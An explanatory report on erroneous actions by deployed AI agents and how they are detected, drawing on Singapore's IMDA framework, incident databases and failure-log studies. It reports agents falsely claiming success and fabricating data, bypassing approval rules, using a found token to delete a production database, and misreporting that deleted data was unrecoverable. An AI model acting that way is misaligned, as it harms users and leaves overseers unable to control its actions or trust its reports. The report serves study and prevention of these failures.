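# Erroneous actions by AI agents in deployed work, and how they are detected

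## What an erroneous action is and how an agent comes to take one

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to take several steps towards a goal set by a person. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how refunds work, an agent can issue one. Businesses and public bodies use agents to book appointments, change customer records, cancel tickets and write code, often with a person checking only occasionally. Some of the actions these agents take are wrong even though nobody has attacked them or asked for the wrong thing. For example, an agent may book an appointment on the wrong day, or change a program in a way that breaks something that worked before.

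The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists "erroneous actions" first among the harms from malfunctioning agents. It describes them as incorrect actions, such as "an agent fixing appointments on the wrong date or producing flawed ...". IMDA launched the framework, which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 in May. The examples did not change, since the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) gave them in identical words in its February summary of the first version. Version 1.5 also states that attackers can exploit flawed code and that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health.

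The framework does not supply a standard for what counts as "incorrect." A workable reading is that an action is erroneous if it changes something outside the model in a way that differs from what the user or the applicable rules required. This includes a wrong calendar entry but not a wrong sentence in a chat window.

IMDA advises organisations to test before deployment whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and to repeat these tests over whole workflows in realistic conditions. It also advises them to log what agents do after deployment, prioritising high-risk actions such as changes to database records, and to decide in advance which alerts should halt an agent until a person has checked. In October 2026, IMDA followed with a starter kit for testing agents. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to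 strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, the kit's four steps begin with identifying risks such as erroneous or unauthorised actions and end with continuous monitoring and re-testing.

### One request, from message to booking

In an invented case, a patient of a London clinic writes to the clinic's booking agent on Wednesday 21 October 2026 and asks for an appointment "next Friday at 9". She means 9 a.m. on 30 October, the Friday of the following week.

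The model receives her message together with the clinic's standing instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function in other software, with a name, a short description and a set of arguments to fill in. One tool might look up free slots, and another might create a booking. The model chooses a tool and writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its arguments, such as the date 2026-10-30 and the time 09:00. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and either makes another call or writes a closing message to the patient. A booking may take two or three rounds of this, and a programming job many more. The full log of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results in order, is called its trajectory.

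The model produces only text. The booking software updates the calendar based on that text, usually after checking little more than its format. The doctor will expect the patient on the day shown in the clinic's calendar database, even if the agent told the patient a different day. A database treated as authoritative in this way is called a system of record. An airline's ticketing system is another example.

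### Where the booking can go wrong

An agent can misread an ambiguous request. For example, some English speakers would use "next Friday" to mean 23 October when others would mean 30 October. If the user means 30 October and the agent assumes 23 October without asking, it can carry out every later step correctly but for the wrong day. IMDA calls this semantic misalignment, an incorrect interpretation of what the user intended. Agents can also misread unambiguous requests. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

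A request can also leave out information the agent needs. The patient has not said which doctor she wants or how long the visit should be, and if nobody has given the model today's date, it cannot work out the date of any Friday. A receptionist would ask, but a language model may invent the missing details, because it can nearly always produce something that fits. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, lists missing and invented arguments among the known kinds of tool-call error. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should not act, describes a more extreme case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash made no tool call and fabricated its whole response.

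Suppose instead that the model has the right date but still writes 2026-10-23 into the call, or passes along another patient's number. The booking software would reject 31 November, but it accepts 23 October because it is a valid date. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes such actions as "structurally plausible but semantically incorrect". The review also summarises an earlier study, ToolScan, which identifies seven error types. Software can reject four of them on sight: wrong argument names, wrong argument types, functions that do not exist and invalid formats. A wrong value of the right type gets through, so strict input formats, which IMDA recommends, prevent only some of these errors. An agent can also reason soundly and still make a wrong call. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, has a separate category for agents whose choice of action contradicts their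 preceding reasoning.

Even when an agent makes the right call, the tool may do something other than its name suggests. Suppose the clinic's "create booking" function only holds a slot for fifteen minutes, until a second function confirms it. An agent that relies on the name stops after the first call, and the hold lapses. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which injected faults into a benchmark's tools and ran 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the proper format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, since they also reported problems at a rate of 26.8% where none existed. Prompting agents to check after each call did not close the gap between reported errors and wrong values, and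 models with extended reasoning noticed fewer problems than their counterparts without it.

Then the model has to read the tool's response. If the lookup of free slots returns an empty list because the link to the calendar is down, the agent may tell the patient that 30 October is full, or offer her a slot that it never saw. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in confident fabrication, and it traces this to the moment the agent first accepts the bad data, before any retry. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, at a similar rate of 10–25%, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response included notice of the failure. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state for the agent to report,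 cut the dishonest responses by an order of magnitude.

That success is somewhat at odds with *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where a prompt for extra checks achieved so little. This may be because a named failure state gives the model something to write when it has no value, whereas a check is of little use when the value looks fine. These percentages describe runs with a broken tool and don't measure how often tools break in ordinary work. Agents also misread results from tools that work properly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers groups of agents that work together, counts 1,430 runs in which agents failed to find, interpret, share or check evidence and tool results. Some agents misread a result, and others had a relevant result but did not pass it on to the agents that needed it.

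Finally the agent writes to the patient. The run was meant to end with the message "You are booked for Friday 30 October at 9", and the model can produce it whether or not the booking went through. If it did not, the message describes what the agent intended instead of what happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that is not recorded in the database.

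Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on a benchmark that simulates customers and grades each run by the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, so roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs ended in a false claim of success. On telecom tasks, they claimed success in 3% of failed runs. The simulated telecom customer can independently check whether the task was done, and Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims, but notes that one such setting cannot prove it. The same paper reports a much higher figure, 75.8%, on a benchmark of personal apps. That figure is a poor guide to present systems because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and covers only failed runs in which the agent had recorded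 an explicit verdict on its own work.

A silent error is an erroneous action that raises no error message and that the agent reports as a success. False success is a slightly wider term, since it also covers runs in which the agent changed nothing. How hard a silent error is to notice depends a good deal on how the agent words its report. If the agent wrongly books 23 October and writes "You are booked for Friday 23 October", the patient can object right away. If it writes "You are all set for next Friday", she probably won't discover the mistake until she arrives at the reception desk.

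### Errors, unauthorised actions and attacks

IMDA lists unauthorised actions separately from erroneous ones. An unauthorised action falls outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, for instance when an agent goes ahead without the human approval that company policy requires. An action is erroneous if it produces the wrong outcome, even if the agent had permission to take it. A clinic agent with full booking rights makes an authorised error if it books a patient for 23 October when she needed 30 October. If it books the right date but skips a rule that a receptionist must confirm new bookings, the outcome is correct but the action is unauthorised. Correct outcomes reached without authority may be common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure in 27–78% of the runs graded as successes on a customer-service benchmark.

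In real cases the two often occur together, partly because an agent that meets an obstacle to a legitimate goal may look for a way round it. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave an Australian example at the launch of the starter kit, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. An agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. The user wanted the booking, but nobody had authorised the removal, and from the other person's side it was a wrong change to the record.

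Approval rules are another reason, because they exist to catch errors. An agent that skips one commits a breach and also removes a chance for someone to notice the wrong date. The cases in *AgentAbstain* include agents that identified a constraint and then rationalised going ahead, and agents that devised a way around a required gate. The study describes 25 such cases individually, which shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

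Conflicting permissions make the distinction even less clear. The clinic's software lets the agent book any free slot for any patient, but this patient agreed to only one slot. Whether the agent had the authority to make the 23 October booking depends on which permission is meant.

An attack can produce the same wrong booking as an ordinary mistake about a date, but it has a different cause. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent reads it as a command. Unlike an ordinary mistake, an attacker searches for weak spots and adapts when the defender closes them. Singapore covers the security of agents in a separate document, an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems that the Cyber Security Agency released on 17 June 2026 (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2026).

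### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

A wrong booking takes effect as soon as the software executes the call, whereas a reader may catch a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. By the time anyone checks the booking, the slot on 23 October is closed to other patients and the one on 30 October may be taken. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for people to detect and prevent every bad action in real time, and that reviewers who must approve everything get tired and start to trust the machine too much.

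Other people and programs also rely on the entry. The reminder service texts the date it finds in the database, and the practice manager plans the doctor's Friday around it, though neither makes a new mistake. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order far too much or too little because of it.

An action is reversible if someone can easily restore the earlier state, and irreversible if nobody can. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers obligations such as a contract or a sale. In *AgentAbstain*, models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took irreversible actions without asking for confirmation.

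The clinic's booking error is easy to reverse on Wednesday afternoon, when a receptionist can move the appointment in seconds. By 30 October, the patient has taken the morning off work and has perhaps waited nine days with a symptom that needed attention, and correcting the database can't undo that. Whether an error can be reversed therefore depends on when somebody notices it as well as on the type of action, which is why silent errors are harmful.

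Silent errors are also hard to count. If the patient gives up and goes elsewhere, the clinic's records show a missed appointment but no error. Incident reports describe harm to actual users, but they cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported, and they omit the number of actions that went well. Researchers can use logs of failed runs to trace an error to the step where it began, but only if they already know that the run failed. Controlled tests of calendar tasks, office work, customer service and coding have known right answers, so researchers can calculate error rates, but only for tasks they have written or selected. Trials of remedies measure how many errors a monitor, an approval step or an undo function catches or repairs, and how much delay and how many false alarms it causes.

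## What reported incidents show

Two incidents from 2026 are documented well enough for an outsider to follow step by step. One is a cancelled flight, known mainly from what the passenger has said. The other is a deleted database, which the customer and the company that stored the data have both written about, though they disagree on some points.

### A cancelled flight home

Colleen McCarthy had used Delta Air Lines frequent-flyer miles to book a return trip from New York to Los Angeles, and wanted to cancel only the outward flight. Delta Concierge, an AI assistant in the airline's app, told her that it had cancelled that flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked", but both flights had been cancelled. McCarthy complained on X on 3 August 2026, and the travel blog View from the Wing (2026) wrote about the case.

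Her best evidence is the refund confirmation, which she posted. It lists both flights, DL752 out and DL938 home, and shows that Delta returned all 32,400 miles and the full $11.20 in taxes. The refund number is given as "null", a programming term for a missing value. The airline's own record therefore contradicts the assistant's message. The assistant is unlikely to have misread her request, because its message restated the request correctly.

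The rest of the story relies on McCarthy's account. She says Delta's staff told her they could not help, and that a one-way ticket home would now cost almost twice as much. View from the Wing includes no reply from Delta.

The blogger says his explanation is a guess. A return trip can be a single ticket with two coupons, so dropping one flight may require the airline to reissue the ticket. Concierge may have asked to cancel the whole ticket, or Delta's ticketing software may have treated a narrower request as a request to cancel the whole ticket. The assistant then described what the customer had wanted without checking what the system had done.

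The public documents are consistent with two versions of this explanation, which call for different repairs. If the agent sent the wrong tool call, Delta has to fix the agent. If the ticketing software turned a correct call into a full cancellation, a better model would have made no difference. Delta could tell which happened from the agent's trajectory and the ticketing logs.

The blogger adds that the higher price may have been correct, since a one-way ticket on Delta can cost more than a return ticket. If so, the agent's mistake was refunding her ticket before telling her the new price and asking whether she accepted it. An agent that avoided this mistake might have offered her the same expensive option, but she would have kept her seat while she decided.

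Human staff make this kind of mistake too. View from the Wing describes a Delta employee who voided a passenger's entire ticket while adjusting it more than a decade ago, and a Virgin Atlantic employee who cancelled a reader's business-class seat without permission in July 2026. The blogger sees a difference in scale, because a faulty automated process can repeat the same error thousands of times. Delta's marketing chief had said in June that Concierge reached 5% of app users and would reach all of them the following month. If the fault was systematic, other passengers who tried to drop only an outward flight would have run into it as well, but we can't tell from a single complaint how many did.

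Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Delta is also working with Amazon Web Services on rules that its agents cannot break when rebooking passengers. That work does not explain what happened to McCarthy's ticket.

### A deleted production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud company Railway.

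The founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and searched until it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

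The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live production database that the rental firms depended on. Within nine seconds, Railway's software had carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the backups kept with the database had also disappeared from view.

This error was much easier to notice than a cancelled seat. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but doesn't say how he first noticed it. His company then restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

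The founder announced that Railway had recovered the data, although early coverage had treated the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), described the database's "irretrievable destruction". Railway's Abdelwahab also says, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer got everything back. By his account, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

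The accounts differ on how long the recovery took. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane, the founder, and Cooper both said it took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. But Crane had written on Saturday that Cooper had already replied to him on X, and that more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Both accounts can be true if the 30 minutes started with a later conversation. The interruption for the rental firms began on Friday afternoon and lasted at least 30 hours, ending sometime that weekend.

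The reports also differ by a day on the date of the incident. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the incident on 25 April, while Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April. The founder's post, published on Saturday 25 April, refers to "yesterday afternoon" and to a Friday, so 24 April is almost certainly right.

The two companies also disagree about whether a token's powers could be limited. Crane says Railway offered no way to do this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much power. Each has an interest in his own version, so the points they agree on are the most reliable. Both say that a token with full powers was stored in a file, and that a deletion ordered through Railway's API took effect at once,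 while one ordered through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended that delay to API deletions.

When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. The founder treats this as a confession. Live Science points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An apology written in reply to an angry question is weak evidence about what caused an action earlier in the run. Parts of the explanation can be checked in the log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before acting.

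The rule that the agent quoted against itself in its apology forbids destructive "git commands", which are commands for a program that tracks versions of code. A command to delete a storage volume is not a git command. The agent wrote that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentions, and most people would agree, but software that enforced the rule word for word would have allowed the command.

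### Other cases

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, collected 695 incidents, several of which resemble the PocketOS case. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had imposed an explicit freeze on changes. The agent admitted the deletion but wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Had he believed it, he would have given up recoverable data. Delta's assistant had also misreported the state of the records, by reporting a success that did not happen.

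In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. According to Wang and colleagues, who rely on a single entry in an incident database, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon has publicly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that the outage was an AI failure. In both accounts the agent had access it should not have had, but they differ on whether deleting a live environment with that access was also a mistake by the agent.

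The gym case that Ng Cher Pong of IMDA described took place in Melbourne and involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Wang and colleagues add that the agent removed the other member from the waitlist while testing what it could do in the booking system. When it was asked to reverse the change, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, and may never have learned why they lost their place.

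Appointments on the wrong date, IMDA's example of an erroneous action, rarely appear in these reports. SaaStr's marketing agents have confused past events with future ones. A post describes an agent sending a job seeker to an interview on the wrong day, but it is anonymous and can only serve as an illustration. Wang and colleagues print no examples of misdated appointments. This scarcity probably reflects what gets reported more than what agents get wrong, since a missed appointment wastes someone's morning and few people would contact a journalist about it.

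### How the Carnegie Mellon study chose its incidents

Wang and colleagues began with two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records). Both summarise publicly reported cases and link to press coverage. The researchers searched the combined 3,754 records, as they stood on 17 June 2026, for incidents involving any of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

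Screening each candidate against its linked reports then excluded 255 and left 695. Among those excluded, the system was not an agent in 135, it caused no actual failure or harm in 52, and in 68 the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

To see what the searches had missed, the researchers randomly sampled 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the searches missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of all that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

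The study uses the word "agent" broadly. The incidents it counts date from 2016 to 2026 and include conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, mishaps with Amazon's Alexa speaker and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Some involve attacks, such as a request that tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The total is therefore far larger than the number of erroneous actions as this report defines them.

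A second classification divides the incidents by the agent's autonomy. Autonomy was rated low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. By this measure, 453 incidents involved low autonomy and 242 high autonomy. Most of the cases that resemble a wrong booking or a deleted file are in the high-autonomy group.

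### Twelve ways to fail

Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in a random sample of 200 incidents and grouped the descriptions into types, which the team revised over more than sixteen rounds. The final list has twelve failure modes in three stages: while the agent is working, once something has gone wrong, and over longer use. As a check, the two researchers coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement on each mode, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

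| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
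| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
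| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person does not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
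| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once handled | 54 | 49 | 5 |

One incident can fall under several modes, so the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 modes per incident. The modes describe what happened between people and the agent, not what went wrong inside the software. For example, the PocketOS deletion appears under "no timely intervention" because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds, but this does not explain why the agent deleted a volume.

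Boundary violations are the largest group. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Many of the low-autonomy cases in this group involve no outside action. When a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Unlike the journalist, who had already paid, she could see the result and discard it.

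### Errors that nobody noticed in time

The failure mode closest to silent errors, "failure goes undetected", accounts for 152 incidents, or 22% of the total. In the 114 low-autonomy cases, the error was usually in finished work that looked correct. For example, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted these errors after publication.

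In the 38 high-autonomy cases, the error could pass into later steps before anyone checked the work. Lovable, a service whose agent builds web applications, produced a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building or publishing the applications caught the flaw. Wang and colleagues report that more than 170 applications went live with it and that one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

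Undetected failures make up 25% of the low-autonomy incidents and 16% of the high-autonomy ones. The database lists only errors that eventually came to light, 152 in all, so this difference does not show that people notice the errors of autonomous agents sooner. Any reader can look up an invented reference in a published report, but a wrong entry in a company's internal records may never reach a person who could recognise it. The researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, since these cover only what the public has heard about.

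### What changes with autonomy

All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but they take different forms. The clearest difference is in the chance to intervene. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a failure too late to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. An agent works in many steps, so in principle someone could intervene between them, but in these incidents the agent had finished or had done the damage before anyone could.

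Even a user who is watching an agent may be unable to stop it. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment saw an OpenClaw agent begin deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Switching it off would not have recalled the technicians who had already left.

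What needs repair also changes with autonomy. It is usually a text or a picture at low autonomy and more often an action at high autonomy, and the action may have destroyed what is needed to undo it. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing temporary files for one project, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop, and the user could not see which files it was deleting as it worked.

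Wang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation sets up an agent, not only on the model. The egg purchase supports this conclusion, since an agent with no means of payment would have returned a list of shops. The PocketOS case does too, since the same bad guess by the same model would have produced an error message if the token had worked only for web domains.

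The study can't show how much the setup matters compared with the model. It compared reports about different products over a decade in which agents became much more capable, and most of the high-autonomy incidents come from the later years. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose tests that keep the model and the task fixed and vary the setup. They also acknowledge that their two levels of autonomy are coarse. A user who approves a plan in advance and one who only reads a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first had a chance to stop the action.

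The reported incidents give reason to doubt that a single safeguard is enough. An approval step fails if the agent skips it, if nobody built one for the operation that matters, or if the approver has stopped reading the requests. Lemkin's freeze was a written prohibition that reached the agent through the same channel as his other instructions, and the agent could treat it as one more instruction to weigh. The agent could not have deleted the database if it had lacked access to it.

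### What the reports leave out

Incident reports can't give error rates without a count of the actions that went well. Suppose, with invented figures, that Delta Concierge handled 100,000 cancellations in a month. If it got one wrong, the error rate was 0.001%. If it got 100 wrong, and 99 of those passengers didn't notice or complained only to Delta, the rate was 0.1%, but the public would still have seen only one post on X.

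The two databases also miss many incidents that did become public. Wang and colleagues compared records with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six incidents in both. If the databases had collected their cases independently, this overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, of which they held 30 between them. The true total is probably higher, because famous cases are likely to enter both databases, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

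Publicity affects which cases people hear about, and perhaps also how those cases end. The PocketOS founder's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. The company got its data back. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee at first told that customer that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. An agent may not have caused that loss, and the two cases may have differed in ways that mattered for recovery.

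Incident records can distort even well-known cases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry that software generated from news coverage, reports "significant data loss" and does not mention that Railway recovered the data. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS serves mainly car rental firms. A researcher who added up harms from entries like this would count a permanent loss that did not occur.

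Errors that are hard to notice rarely reach an incident database. McCarthy could recognise the error in her case, link it to an AI agent and publicise it because she had a refund receipt that contradicted the assistant's message. If Delta had sent no receipt, she might not have found out until she was at the airport in Los Angeles, and might then have mistaken the error for an ordinary booking problem.

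Causes are the hardest thing for outsiders to determine. Wang and colleagues note that neither database records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. Press reports supply some of this when the people involved choose to talk. The PocketOS founder published the command his agent had sent, and Railway explained how its system had handled it, so outsiders can trace that part of the incident. For the cancelled flight, they have only the passenger's stated wish and a refund receipt, because the tool call that connects the two is in Delta's logs.

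## What the logs of failed runs show about where errors enter

Outsiders don't have the logs of McCarthy's flight, but researchers who test agents in simulated workplaces can publish their logs. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built an imaginary software company with its own chat service, code store and file server, where a language model played the agent's colleagues. In one task, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University (2026), reconstructs what an agent running Amazon's Nova Pro model did on this task.

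The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. Its second action in the browser opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. After two guessed web addresses and two web searches failed, it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and began it "Hi Alex". It then answered all 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex's reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

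Xu and colleagues briefly describe an agent that could not find the right person and took a fake shortcut by renaming another user. According to the Villanova researchers, the log shows that the agent renamed itself. In both versions it changed a record that nobody had asked it to change, which was an erroneous action even before its message failed to reach the right person.

### From symptom back to origin

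The symptom of a failure is the step where it becomes visible, and the origin is the step where the error entered the run. In this run, the symptom is that the agent waited. To find the origin, a reader works back through the log and checks what the agent was relying on at each step. The agent waited because it assumed it had asked Alex. It assumed this because it had sent a message that began with his name, although the conversation header showed Mike Chen's. Earlier, it had altered the directory instead of searching it, and the Villanova researchers consider that decision the origin.

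The log doesn't prove the earliest link in this chain. The agent might have written to Mike Chen even if it had left the directory alone, and only a re-run from that point could show whether it would have. Reading a log backwards produces a plausible chain of causes, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Two 2025 collections of logs from multi-agent systems recorded less of the chain. Cemri and colleagues defined fourteen failure modes for MAST, such as "task derailment" and "incorrect verification". Three annotators agreed closely on 15 logs (a kappa of 0.88), but the Villanova researchers point out that a language model labelled the full set of 1,642. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs for Who&When. Human annotators identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The best automatic method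 found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

The Villanova study reuses logs from both collections. It covers 95 failed runs by six systems, 88 of them from Who&When. Most of the tasks were questions that the agents had to answer by searching the web or running code. The researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to identify the earliest error in each run whose consequences reached the final failure, along with the symptom, any evidence against the error and any response to it. They used a fresh instance of Claude for each log and a written protocol with 38 fields.

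They did not measure how far human annotators would agree with Claude, and they write that a human check might well change some of the error-type labels. The human labels in Who&When, which they set aside until the annotation was finished, provide a partial check. The origin Claude identified coincided with the human-labeled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin is consistent with the human label, because a false assumption can enter a plan some time before an agent acts on it. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, but about two thirds of these runs are short, with a median of nine steps, so even a guess has a fair chance of landing that close. In the longer runs the figure was 45%.

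### How early errors enter

In half of the 88 Who&When runs, the error entered within the first 18% of the run. Across all 88, the median gap between the error and its symptom was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126.

The method biases these figures toward the finding. The Villanova researchers looked for the earliest relevant error and usually placed the symptom at the final answer, so the gap between the two was almost certain to be long.

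Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, avoid part of this problem by recording the first visible sign of trouble in a run. They studied 1,794 runs by coding agents that type commands into a terminal, covering 89 tasks and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled every label. Their agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, though some of it may come from starting with the same draft.

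The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The point after which the agent never recovered came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared at about step 16.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there.

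### What kind of errors they are

In 40 of the 95 Villanova runs (42%), the failure began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25 runs (26%), it began with a fabrication, where an agent asserted a fact or a check without any basis, or filled in a dummy value. One agent passed the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool as if it were a real key, and the tool reported success. In ten runs, an agent misread or dropped a result it had received. The other 20 began with a bad handoff between agents (8), a fault in a tool or its interface (7), a defective task description (4) or the outside environment (1).

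Zhao and colleagues sort causes differently but reach a similar result. In 57.9% of their failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. In 32.8%, it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4%, something in the environment blocked it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, an assumption that the agent never verified. For example, an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared folder using "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights. It received an error that the program was not found, but concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else.

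If most errors arise this way, giving a model more knowledge will prevent only some of them. But the proportions may have shifted, because newer versions have replaced most of the seven models. The proportions also varied between the 21 combinations of model and agent software that Zhao and colleagues tested, with misused information accounting for 44% of failures in one combination and 80% in another.

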